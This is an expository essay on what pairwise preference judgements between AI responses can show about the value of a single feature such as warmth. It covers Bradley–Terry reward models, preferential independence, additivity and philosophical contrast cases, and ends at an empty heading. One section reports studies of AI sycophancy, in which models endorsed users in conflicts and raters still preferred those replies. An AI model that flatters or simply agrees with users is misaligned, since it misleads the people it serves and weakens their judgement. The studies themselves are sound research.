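# Inferring the value of one feature from pairwise preferences between AI responses

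## Preferences between AI responses and the features behind them

Much of what developers know about the answers people want from AI systems comes from paired comparison. A person, called a rater, sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. This choice is called a preference judgement. Researchers collect many of these judgements and try to infer from them which properties of a response people care about.

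Take a simple case. The prompt is a health question, "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", and one response is plain and correct: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The other response contains the same sentence word for word, but a warm one comes before it: "It's wonderful that you want to look after yourself." A rater reads both and picks the warm response. (The question and the plain answer come from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, who built many such pairs to study models that stand in for human raters. The warm sentence is invented.)

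Readers may too readily conclude from this preference that the rater values warmth, because both responses give the same information and the warm sentence seems to be the only thing that could have decided the choice. They also tend to extend the conclusion to raters in general and to answers on every subject.

Companies change their products based on conclusions about tone. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier, with touches such as "Good question". Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, quoted the company's explanation that it was responding to user feedback that the model had felt too formal. Three months later OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a successor that was "warmer by default". People who give feedback have usually reacted to whole responses, so somebody has to work out how much of the reaction concerned tone.

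### Who makes preference judgements, and what for

Raters may be paid crowdworkers, specialists in a subject or ordinary users of a chatbot. One large public dataset, PRISM, drew on crowdworkers recruited in late 2023 for geographic and demographic diversity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the responses of 1,396 of them, born in 75 countries. Up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Although participants did not choose between answers directly, two unequal scores for the same prompt imply a preference. In the median conversation, the best-rated answer scored 52 points higher than the worst.

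One of the three main uses of preference judgements is ranking models. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes LMArena, an open platform that researchers created to compare language models. Users choose between two models' answers, and a model that wins often ranks high, regardless of why users preferred its answers.

Developers also use preference judgements to train reward models, which score responses. They then use the scores to train other models or select among their outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Any preference for warmth in the judgements can carry over into the scores and then into the finished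 assistant's behaviour.

Researchers also use human judgements to check automated judges, which are language models prompted to choose the better of two responses in place of a human rater. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), for example, the judge receives a short text on what a group of users wants, the user's request and both responses, and compares the responses in both orders. Such judges are cheap, but they may not choose as people would. To test this, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs for every property they studied, and counted how often a model's choice differed from the human majority.

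### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

All three uses need a way to turn many separate choices into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a paper by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives every response a score and makes the chance of choosing response A over response B depend on the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

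Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the warm exercise answer scores 1 point more than the plain one, its predicted chance of being chosen is 73%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same 73% as scores of 103 and 102, so no amount of choice data can distinguish the two cases. To get definite numbers, an analyst has to fix the overall level by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. A high score therefore doesn't show that a response is good, because the choice between two responses looks the same in the data whether both are excellent or both are dangerous.

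Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, one could add 10 points to the score of every answer about exercise and leave the scores of answers about tax law alone without changing any predicted choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores support comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. For warmth, paired choices can therefore show only how much higher the warm answer to a given question scores than the plain answer to that question.

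Fitting a reward model is an application of the same formula. As Lambert describes the common design, developers add a small layer to a language model so that it produces one number for a prompt and a response together. For each judged pair, the training procedure subtracts the score of the rejected response from the score of the chosen one and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the choice the rater actually made:

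$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the chosen response leads by 1 point, the penalty is about 0.31. If it trails by 1 point, the penalty is about 1.31, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the gap. The warm exercise answer would be one chosen response among many thousands in this calculation, and no label would identify its opening sentence as what distinguished it.

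The Bradley–Terry model is a simplification, as its users generally know. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and says that using it does not commit anyone to the view that human values are a single number. The model gives each response one overall score, with no separate terms for properties such as warmth or length. Inferring the value of one property therefore requires an assumption about how properties make up the score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall with an early example from 1973, which treated a competitor's score as a weighted sum of its features. Whether such an assumption suits AI responses is a separate question from whether the Bradley–Terry formula does.

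### Features, contexts and controlled pairs

A feature is a describable property of a response, such as its length, tone, use of lists or correctness. A program can measure some features, such as length, directly from the text, but warmth is harder to measure. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. By that definition, warmth depends partly on the reader's impression. Adding the opening sentence to the exercise answer changes the text, but whether it makes the answer warmer depends on how people take it.

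Warmth is also a matter of degree, so comparing a "warm" response with a "plain" one usually means comparing more warmth with less. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm chatbot and others a neutral one, then asked how warm it had seemed. The warm version averaged 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78, which the researchers considered high for a chatbot without emojis or emotional language.

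The context of a feature consists of the prompt, the other features of the response, and the rater. For the warm opening, the context includes a question about exercise, a correct one-sentence answer, and the particular person reading the response.

A controlled pair is two responses to the same prompt, made to differ in one chosen feature and as little else as possible. The exercise answers come close to this, but most pairs that people meet in practice do not. OpenAI illustrated the new tone of GPT-5.1 with two answers to a stressed user who wanted relaxation tips. The older model's answer opened with a neutral line about simple ways to ease stress, and the newer model's opened with "I've got you, Ron — that's totally normal". But the older answer also gave eleven suggestions, sorted mostly by how long they take, while the newer one gave six, sorted by the kind of stress. A reader who prefers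 the newer answer may like the greeting, the shorter list or the way it is organised, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

Yazan and colleagues took more care with the answers in their own experiment. They had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, then gave every rewrite the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. The facts in each pair were meant to stay the same while the manner changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise used a language model to rewrite responses so that one version had more of a feature, such as jargon or flattery, while the rest stayed roughly the same.

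Even when a pair is well made, the effect of its feature may depend on the level of another feature or on the context, which is called an interaction. A cheerful sentence that suits a question about exercise might irritate someone who has asked about the side effects of chemotherapy, or a different rater who asked about exercise. One preference text in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* calls for an assistant that is "warm and caring", while another calls for one that avoids small talk and doesn't pretend to be human. OpenAI observes that preferences about style vary between people and even between conversations. If warmth interacts strongly with the context or the rater, "do people value warmth?" has no single answer, and researchers have to vary the context deliberately to find out whether it does.

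### Being preferred and being good

In the exercise example, saying that the rater "values" warmth means only that the added warmth makes her more likely to choose the response, not that she would list warmth among her priorities. Chen and colleagues could compare stated priorities with scores because PRISM participants had said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them before they scored any. Participants who prioritised an attribute favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But they did not favour responses that scored higher on the text measures the researchers had computed to represent it. Response length and formatting, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely tied to participants' scores as those text measures were.

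A choice is even weaker evidence that the preferred feature is good for the person choosing. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them excessively, shows this most clearly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. Some read a reply that endorsed their behaviour, and others read one that sided with the community. In the first of these experiments, with 804 participants, the endorsing reply raised participants' sense of being in the right by roughly 62% and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by roughly 28%. Across the studies, participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality and trusted the models more, so a developer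 who selected replies by preference alone would have chosen the harmful ones.

That experiment also varied style separately from content, making some replies of each kind warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on either outcome. On this evidence, the harm came from telling people they were right rather than from a warm style.

Warmth may still do harm in other circumstances. Yazan and colleagues had 199 participants answer six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. This is an interaction between warmth and correctness, which a rater's preference between two correct answers about exercise cannot reveal.

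Researchers disagree about whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models on conversations with warmly rewritten answers and found that the probability of an incorrect response rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy held up, so they attribute the loss to warmth. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, also trained models on answers with their original tone and saw losses there too. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a test of common falsehoods fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with the original answers and by the same amount with warm ones. They attribute the loss to the mismatch between chat data and factual tests. Neither result refutes the other, because the original-tone control differs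 from the cold one and was run on different models. A rater's choice between two fixed answers has no bearing on this dispute, which is about the effects of training.

The inference from a preferred response to a valued feature is therefore about what raters prefer. Concluding that assistants should be warmer requires a further argument, for instance that people's choices in that setting follow their interests closely enough.

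### Where the inference can fail

The inference can fail in three ways, even if it is taken only as a claim about what raters prefer. The responses may differ in something besides warmth, for example because a rewrite was imperfect. The rater's choice may not reflect a real preference between the two responses. Even without these problems, the preference may not hold for other prompts, responses or raters, which is why researchers test for interactions before they generalise.

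## What one comparison can and cannot establish

A single choice between the two exercise answers shows only that one person picked the warm response on one occasion. To conclude that people value warmth, an analyst must make several assumptions that the choice itself doesn't establish.

| Claim | Assumption needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| The rater chose the warm response this time. | The record of the choice is accurate. |
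| The rater prefers the warm response. | The choice reflects a lasting preference, not a slip or an accident of presentation. |
| Warmth accounts for that preference in this pair. | No other difference between the two responses decided it. |
| Raters prefer more warmth on average, over a stated mix of contexts. | This pair is representative of the mix, or at least effects elsewhere do not outweigh it. |
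| Raters prefer more warmth in every context. | Preferential independence: the preferred level of warmth is the same whatever accompanies it. |
| Warmth adds a fixed amount to a response's value everywhere. | Additivity: each feature makes its own constant contribution. |

The claims become more demanding down the table, but the later ones don't always imply the earlier ones. If warmth adds a fixed positive amount everywhere, raters prefer it in every context, and so on average over any mix of contexts. But they could prefer warmth on average without preferring it in this pair.

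A single choice may not reflect the rater's preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater for whom the warm answer scores one point higher still picks the plain one 27% of the time, so analysts usually want repeated judgements. If these show a preference for the warm answer, and analysts have ruled out other differences between the texts, "warmth accounts for the preference" means that the rater would not have preferred that answer if it had lacked its warmth but was otherwise the same. This claim applies only to that pair, and the warm sentence may have swayed the rater only because a correct answer followed it.

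The remaining claims are about responses that the rater has not judged. Suppose warmth adds 1 point to a correct answer's score and subtracts 2 points from a wrong answer's score. If 80% of the answers are correct, warmth raises the average score by 0.4 points. If half are correct, it lowers the average by 0.5 points. Comparing two correct answers gives the analyst information only about how warmth affects correct answers.

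### The smallest case: four responses

The difficulty appears even with two features that have two levels each. If we add a wrong version of both the warm and the plain exercise answers, with the false claim that exercise weakens the heart, we have four responses: warm-correct, plain-correct, warm-wrong and plain-wrong. A rater can rank them without ties in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

In 12 of these rankings, warm-correct is above plain-correct. Swapping the two wrong answers in any of the 12 produces another of the 12, because the correct answers stay where they were. The 12 rankings therefore form pairs that differ only in the order of the wrong answers, so warm-wrong is below plain-wrong in exactly 6 of them. Observing that the rater prefers the warm correct answer eliminates half of the original rankings but leaves the order of the wrong answers as uncertain as before. Shelly Kagan uses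 the term "additive fallacy" for the mistake moral philosophers make when they assume that a factor must make the same difference in a second case as in the first.

It might seem that some common sense about correctness would help. Suppose the rater also prefers a correct answer to a wrong one in the same tone. Only three rankings are then left:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Preferred wrong answer |
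|---|---|
| warm-correct, plain-correct, warm-wrong, plain-wrong | warm |
| warm-correct, warm-wrong, plain-correct, plain-wrong | warm |
| warm-correct, plain-correct, plain-wrong, warm-wrong | plain |

The warmer wrong answer ranks above the other wrong answer in two of the three rankings, but that doesn't mean the rater probably prefers it, because we have no reason to treat the three rankings as equally likely. If the rater puts both correct answers above both wrong ones, as many people would, the middle ranking drops out. The warmer wrong answer wins in one of the remaining rankings and loses in the other, so knowing that the rater values correctness doesn't settle whether they prefer warmth in a wrong answer.

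### Preferential independence and the direction of a preference

The missing assumption has a standard definition in decision theory. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, use it to build compact descriptions of what a person prefers. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be any two levels of a feature, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be any two settings of everything else. The feature is preferentially independent of the rest if, in every such case,

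$$x_1 y_1 \succeq x_2 y_1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_1 y_2 \succeq x_2 y_2,$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as, for this person". For the four exercise answers, this means that warm-correct is at least as good as plain-correct exactly when warm-wrong is at least as good as plain-wrong. Of the 12 rankings that fit the observed choice, the assumption removes the 6 in which the direction reverses. One comparison is then enough to establish the direction for wrong answers too.

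Some ordinary preferences violate this condition. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a diner who always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, but wants white wine with the fish soup and red wine with the vegetable soup. The diner's preference about wine depends on the soup, but the preference about soup doesn't depend on the wine. The last ranking in the table above has the same structure, with correctness in place of soup and warmth in place of wine. This rater always prefers the correct answer, but likes a friendly opening on a correct answer and finds it irritating on a wrong one. Independence can therefore hold for one feature and fail for the other, so showing that correctness matters in both tones does not show that tone matters in the same way for correct and wrong answers.

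Checking the condition directly takes many comparisons. If ten other features of a response can each be present or absent, warmth has to be tested in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations for each prompt. The definition also concerns one person's ranking, and Boutilier and colleagues note that rankings vary between people. Applying one rater's result to another therefore means assuming that the two are alike in this respect.

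Conditional preferential independence is a weaker assumption and often easier to defend. It holds when a rater's preference about one feature doesn't depend on some features once certain others are held fixed. For example, a rater might prefer warmth whatever the answer's length or format, provided the answer is correct. One comparison between correct answers would then support a conclusion about correct answers of other lengths and formats, but not about wrong ones.

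Even where independence holds without exception, it carries over the direction of a preference but not its size. Suppose a rater prefers warm to plain at both levels of correctness, and correct to wrong in both tones. Warm-correct must then be the best response and plain-wrong the worst, but comparisons that change only one feature at a time cannot establish whether plain-correct is better than warm-wrong. Finding out whether the rater would give up correctness for warmth requires comparing those two responses or measuring how strong each preference is.

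In the extreme case, a real preference for a feature may almost never affect a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes Alice, who judges houses by cost, then quality, then neighbourhood, and turns to a later criterion only if the earlier ones leave a tie. Shown two cheap, low-quality houses, she takes the one in the better neighbourhood. Like a controlled pair, this comparison shows that she cares about neighbourhoods, but not that a difference in cost would have made the neighbourhood irrelevant. Similarly, a rater who uses warmth only to break ties between equally correct and clear answers would show a preference for it in controlled pairs, but warmth would decide few choices between ordinary responses, which usually differ in other ways.

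If warmth adds 1 point to a correct answer and 0.2 points to a wrong one, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the warm version will be chosen 73% of the time when the answers are correct and 55% of the time when they are wrong. Warmth is preferred in both cases, so preferential independence holds, but an analyst who applied the 73% to wrong answers would badly overstate the appeal of warmth in them.

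### Additivity and the cancellation conditions

To carry over the amount as well, one needs additivity, which for tone and correctness means that the value of a response is a sum:

$$V(\text{response}) = v_{\text{tone}} + v_{\text{correctness}}$$

The term for warmth is then the same number whether the answer is right or wrong. It is not obvious how to test this when raters report only which response they prefer. The theory of conjoint measurement addresses this by giving conditions under which a ranking of combinations could have come from adding up separate amounts. The economist Gérard Debreu published one version in 1960 in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, which had circulated as a discussion paper the year before (Debreu, 1959). The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently developed an algebraic version, which they published in 1964.

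Their tests are called cancellation conditions because they remove whatever the two sides of a comparison have in common. Single cancellation requires that if two responses share a level of one feature, changing that shared level does not change which response the rater prefers. This is preferential independence applied to one feature at a time. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) describe the case where a person's preferences are also complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (the person never prefers options in a circle). If the set of options is finite or countable, each feature then has its own scale, and overall value increases with each scale but need not be their sum.

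Double cancellation is a stricter test and needs at least three levels of each feature. Suppose a rater ranks nine exercise answers that combine three degrees of warmth with three degrees of accuracy, and 9 marks the best:

| | Wrong | Partly right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Warm | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Very warm | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise down every column and along every row, so single cancellation holds for both features. The ranking is also additive. To show this, we can assign 0, 2 and 6 points to the three degrees of warmth, and 0, 3 and 8 to the three degrees of accuracy. The totals are then 0, 3 and 8 in the plain row, 2, 5 and 10 in the warm row, and 6, 9 and 14 in the very warm row. The order of these totals matches the ranks in the table.

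Now let two neighbouring ranks change places, so that the very warm wrong answer beats the plain right one:

| | Wrong | Partly right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Warm | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Very warm | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks still rise down every column and along every row, but no assignment of points can reproduce them. To see why, write $w$ for the points that come from warmth and $a$ for those from accuracy. The rater puts the warm, right answer (8) above the very warm, partly right one (7), and the plain, partly right answer (3) above the warm, wrong one (2). If value were a sum, it would follow that

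$$w_{\text{warm}} + a_{\text{right}} > w_{\text{very warm}} + a_{\text{partly}}$$

$$w_{\text{plain}} + a_{\text{partly}} > w_{\text{warm}} + a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Add the two lines together. The terms $w_{\text{warm}}$ and $a_{\text{partly}}$ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

$$w_{\text{plain}} + a_{\text{right}} > w_{\text{very warm}} + a_{\text{wrong}}$$

The plain, right answer should therefore beat the very warm, wrong one, and it does in the first table (6 against 5) but not in the second (5 against 6). The second ranking might come from a rater who is most swayed by lavish warmth when the answer has no other merit. In both tables the rater prefers more warmth at every level of accuracy, so knowing only which response wins in a pair that differs just in warmth would not distinguish the two tables.

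With only two tones and two levels of correctness, no ranking can fail this test, and if both features satisfy single cancellation, some set of points always reproduces the order. Passing the test with three levels does not quite prove additivity either, because the full theory adds technical conditions on how finely the levels of each feature vary, and no finite set of judgements can check those directly. For three or more features, Debreu showed that an additive representation exists if every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest, and preferences and features vary continuously. For responses this would mean, for instance, that a rater who prefers a long, warm answer to a short, plain one when both are correct also does so when both are wrong. This is a strong assumption, since even for the loudness of sounds in two ears, which is much simpler than the quality of a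 text, psychologists who tested double cancellation got conflicting results.

Analysts who claim that effects are additive must also specify the scale. A ranking fixes only the order of the totals, so an analyst can stretch or compress the numbers as long as the order stays the same. Bradley–Terry scores cannot be stretched or compressed this way, because that would change the predicted shares of choices. For example, if the Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for plain-wrong, 0.2 for warm-wrong, 2 for plain-correct and 3 for warm-correct, their order is compatible with an additive rule, but warmth adds 1 point to a correct answer and 0.2 to a wrong one. Since raters compare only answers to the same prompt, analysts cannot use rankings to test additivity across prompts. They have to measure the advantage of warmth within each prompt and compare its size across prompts.

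### What "other things equal" leaves open

When a rater chooses the warmer response in a controlled pair, it is natural to say that the rater prefers warmth, other things being equal. Philosophers have studied such statements, often under the Latin name *ceteris paribus*, since the 1950s. The logician Sven Ove Hansson opens his paper on them with a conversation in which he told his wife that a round table was better than a square one, an example that Boutilier and colleagues reproduce. He meant that a round table is better than any square one that is much the same in height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table is better than every square one.

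In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright made this idea precise with a principle he called amplification. Preferring $p$ to $q$ means that, for any circumstance $r$ not specified by $p$ or $q$, one prefers $p$ with $r$ to $q$ with $r$, and $p$ without $r$ to $q$ without $r$. *Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007) gives the example of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella whether or not she has her boots. She may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them, which is consistent with her first preference because the boots differ between the two options. The paper sorts the possibilities into zones within which the other things are the same, and the preference must hold in every zone.

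Read as a general preference, "the rater prefers warmth, other things equal" is a claim about every context. The controlled pair showed only that the rater prefers warmth with the other things equal at one particular level, for this question, this correct sentence and this length. Because the same words can also describe how someone made a comparison, an analyst can shift between the two meanings without changing the wording. The analyst can avoid this by stating the level, as in "among correct one-sentence answers to a question about exercise".

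It also matters which things have to be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white isn't. This is an exception to his preference only if freedom from poison isn't one of the "other things" that must be equal. Similarly, the warm opening adds nine words to the exercise answer. If length must be equal, the plain answer needs nine words of something else, and the rater will react to those as well. If length may vary, the rater is comparing a warm, longer answer with a plain, shorter one. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they test different things. Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* derives preferences between states of affairs from a set of alternatives that are complete enough for the context, though not in every detail. For a rating task, somebody has to decide what a complete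 enough description must include.

Many everyday statements of preference have yet another meaning, "other things being normal". A person who says she prefers red wine to white may be assuming that she is not eating fish. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that this reading is weaker, because it leaves abnormal cases open, and that the logic doesn't specify which conditions are normal. "People prefer warm answers" is probably often meant this way, with correct answers to everyday questions as the normal case. It may well be true in that sense, but a developer could then infer little from it about wrong answers or about questions from people in distress, where a mistaken generalisation could do the most harm.

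### Why "no preference" does not mean "never matters"

Suppose instead that the rater has no preference between the two exercise answers. Concluding that warmth makes no difference to this person requires preferential independence, just as the positive conclusion did. The definition covers ties, so if independence holds, indifference between the correct answers implies indifference between the wrong ones. Without independence, the tie shows only that the rater is indifferent between these two answers.

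A feature can matter in other comparisons and still produce a tie in this one, for several ordinary reasons. A rater who likes warmth in answers to light questions but dislikes it in answers to serious ones may be indifferent to it when the question falls in between. Another feature may make warmth irrelevant, for example when both answers are in a language she can't read. Warmth may also have two offsetting effects in the same pair, if she enjoys the friendliness but resents the extra words.

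A tie on average is also poor evidence of indifference. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, someone choosing evening dress wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, because white would look too colourless, and a white shirt if they differ, because red would look too flashy. The jacket and trousers can each be black or white, so there are four combinations, and each shirt wins in two of them. Counting wins over an even mix of the four would suggest that shirt colour is unimportant, although the wearer has a definite preference in every case. Separating the cases by jacket colour alone wouldn't reveal the pattern, because each shirt would still win once with each jacket, so the jacket and trousers have to be considered together.

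A tie is also limited evidence of equal value. Sören Halldén, who published an early logic of "better" in 1957, distinguished two senses of equal value. In the weaker sense, neither of two things is better than the other. In the stronger sense, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. A rater who marks "no preference" has reported at most the weaker sense. To support the stronger one, an analyst would have to compare both exercise answers with a range of other responses and find that they win and lose against the same ones.

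### When one comparison is informative

People often learn from a single comparison, and they can be right to do so, because they know how similar features have behaved before. A simple calculation shows how much the inference depends on this knowledge. Suppose that, before the rater chooses, an analyst thinks warm and plain are equally likely to win between the correct answers. Let $q$ be the analyst's probability that whichever tone wins there would also win between the wrong answers. Once the warm correct answer has won, the probability that the warm wrong answer would win is $q$.

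If the analyst treats all 24 rankings as equally likely, $q$ is one half and the observation has no bearing on wrong answers. But suppose earlier tests with similar raters had compared features of tone in both correct and wrong answers, and the direction of preference had stayed the same nine times out of ten. Then a $q$ near 0.9 would be reasonable, and one new comparison between correct answers would be quite informative about wrong ones. The earlier tests must have varied the relevant part of the context, which here is whether the answers were correct. A thousand comparisons between correct answers would firmly establish that raters like warmth in correct answers, but would give no reason to raise $q$.

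Knowing the rater's reasons can also help. Von Wright distinguished intrinsic preferences, which rest on liking alone, from extrinsic ones, which rest on a reason. One person may prefer claret to hock because she likes the taste, and another because she thinks it is healthier. Both choose claret, but only the second would change her mind if she learned that it was no healthier. Similarly, a rater may enjoy a friendly tone for its own sake, or may take it as a sign that the answer was written with care. If the rater takes it as a sign of care, the preference should weaken when the answer is obviously careless.

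The rater's beliefs about a response may therefore matter more than what is true of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre, in which somebody wants to eat a plate of sushi until he learns that the fish is old. A rater who doesn't notice that an exercise answer is wrong is like the diner before he learns about the fish. That rater's preference between correct answers may be a good guide to his preference between wrong ones, because both pairs look correct to him. It is a much poorer guide for a rater who spots the error.

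Analysts can also ask raters directly what their preferences depend on. Boutilier and colleagues propose a method in which a person first names the other features that could affect her preference about a given feature, then gives her preference for each combination of those. A rater who names only correctness needs to make two comparisons about warmth instead of 1,024. Her answer may be mistaken, since people's stated priorities don't always match their choices, but it is easy to check. If she prefers warmth in correct answers and says that correctness makes no difference to this preference, a single pair of wrong answers in which she reliably prefers the plain one shows that it does.

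## The dispute over contrast cases in philosophy

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by imagining two cases that differ only in that factor and asking whether one is morally worse. This resembles a controlled pair, with the philosopher's moral judgement in place of the rater's choice. Philosophers disagree about how far the result of such a test generalizes to other cases, and their arguments are relevant to what a rater's choice between two exercise answers can show about the value of warmth in other contexts.

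### Rachels's two cousins

The best-known example comes from *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975). In 1973 the American Medical Association adopted a statement that condemned mercy killing but let patients and families decide to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Many people thought this distinction mattered because they believed killing someone is worse than letting someone die. Rachels tested that belief with two stories.

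Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones will also inherit a fortune if his own six-year-old cousin dies. He enters the bathroom with the same plan, but sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head under if necessary.

Rachels judged that Jones behaved no better than Smith, because both men acted for gain and wanted the same outcome. "I only let him die" would be no defence. He concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference. He applied this to medicine, arguing that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons. He suggested that people think otherwise because most killings they hear about are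 murders, while most cases of letting die involve well-meaning doctors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* uses the pair as its classic example of the "contrast strategy". In a later book chapter with the same title, Rachels compared his method to school experiments in which children burn bits of paper of different colours and learn that colour doesn't affect whether paper burns.

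The comparison is apt, but it also shows how the method can mislead. Paper of any colour burns in a flame, but under a magnifying glass in sunlight, dark paper usually catches fire sooner than white paper because it absorbs more light. So even if the children's experiment is perfectly controlled and its result is correct, colour can still matter with a different heat source.

Some critics doubt that Rachels controlled his thought experiment well enough. Hill (2018) argues in *Murdering an Accident Victim* that the two cases could be more similar. Jones could either kill the child or let him die. Smith had no opportunity to let his cousin die, because the cousin was in no danger until Smith attacked him. This difference is like an off-target change, and a better pair of stories might remove it. Shelly Kagan's 1988 objection would apply even to a perfect pair.

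### Kagan's objection

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, gave the name "contrast arguments" to arguments like Rachels's. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, restates his objection as the charge that such arguments quietly assume that value is additive. The charge is easiest to follow if we split Rachels's reasoning into four steps:

1. What Smith did and what Jones did differ only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die.
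2. The two acts are equally bad.
3. The difference between killing and letting die therefore makes no difference to how bad these two acts are.
4. It therefore makes no difference in any other pair of cases, including those involving doctors.

The objection is to the move from step 3 to step 4. Some rule must combine the factors in a case into an overall verdict. If that rule is addition, each factor contributes a fixed amount, so everything the two cases share cancels out and the remaining difference is the same in every such pair. Step 4 then follows. Under other rules, the difference can depend on the factors the two cases share.

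Suppose, for example, that a malicious motive carries a penalty of 100 and a humane one carries none, while killing carries a penalty of 50 and letting die carries 20. One rule adds the two penalties, and another counts only the larger.

| Motive | Rule | Killing | Letting die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Add the penalties | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Humane | Add the penalties | 50 | 20 | 30 |
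| Malicious | Count the larger penalty | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Humane | Count the larger penalty | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Under the second rule, Smith and Jones act equally badly, as Rachels judged, yet a doctor who kills does worse than one who lets die. Smith and Jones's malice is so bad that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't affect the verdict on them. The example works even if nobody believes that morality follows this rule. Rachels's judgement about the cousins fits both the rule and the view that killing is never worse than letting die, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

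Rachels might reply that he was asking only whether killing is worse *in itself*, and that a factor that matters only in combination with certain others does not matter in itself. But that reply is not enough to support his conclusion about doctors. If killing is worse than letting die whenever the motive is humane, the distinction matters to doctors even if it does not matter in itself.

The same objection applies when a contrast does reveal a difference. Finding one pair of cases in which killing is clearly worse does not show that it is worse in every case.

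### Organic unities and the happiness of the wicked

In 1903, long before Kagan wrote, G. E. Moore argued that the value of some wholes, which he called organic unities, differs from the sum of the values of their parts. One of Brown's examples is a team of mediocre footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, assigns numbers to Moore's own example, punishment. The crime has a value of −5, and so does the pain of the punishment. Their combination creates a further good of +6 because the criminal gets what he deserves, so the total is −4. The world would have been better with neither, but once the crime has happened, the punishment improves the total from −5 to −4. If an innocent person suffers the same pain and there is no crime, the total is −5. Comparing punishment with no punishment would then show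 a gain of 1 when the person is guilty and a loss of 5 when the person is innocent.

In another example, which Brown takes from the philosopher Graham Oddie and which draws on Kant, a factor changes direction in the same way. It is better that a virtuous person is happy than unhappy, but better that a vicious person is unhappy than happy. Brown assigns these values to the four possible situations:

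| | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A philosopher who compared only the two virtuous people would conclude that happiness makes things better, and one who compared only the two vicious people would conclude that it makes things worse. Both would have judged their own pair correctly, but happiness, unlike virtue, doesn't satisfy preferential independence here.

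A believer in addition could also use this example to argue that the Kantian view is incoherent, because the step from unhappy to happy is the same in both rows and must therefore have the same value in both. Whether that argument works depends on what "addition" means, which Brown thinks most people on both sides have got wrong.

### Brown's reply

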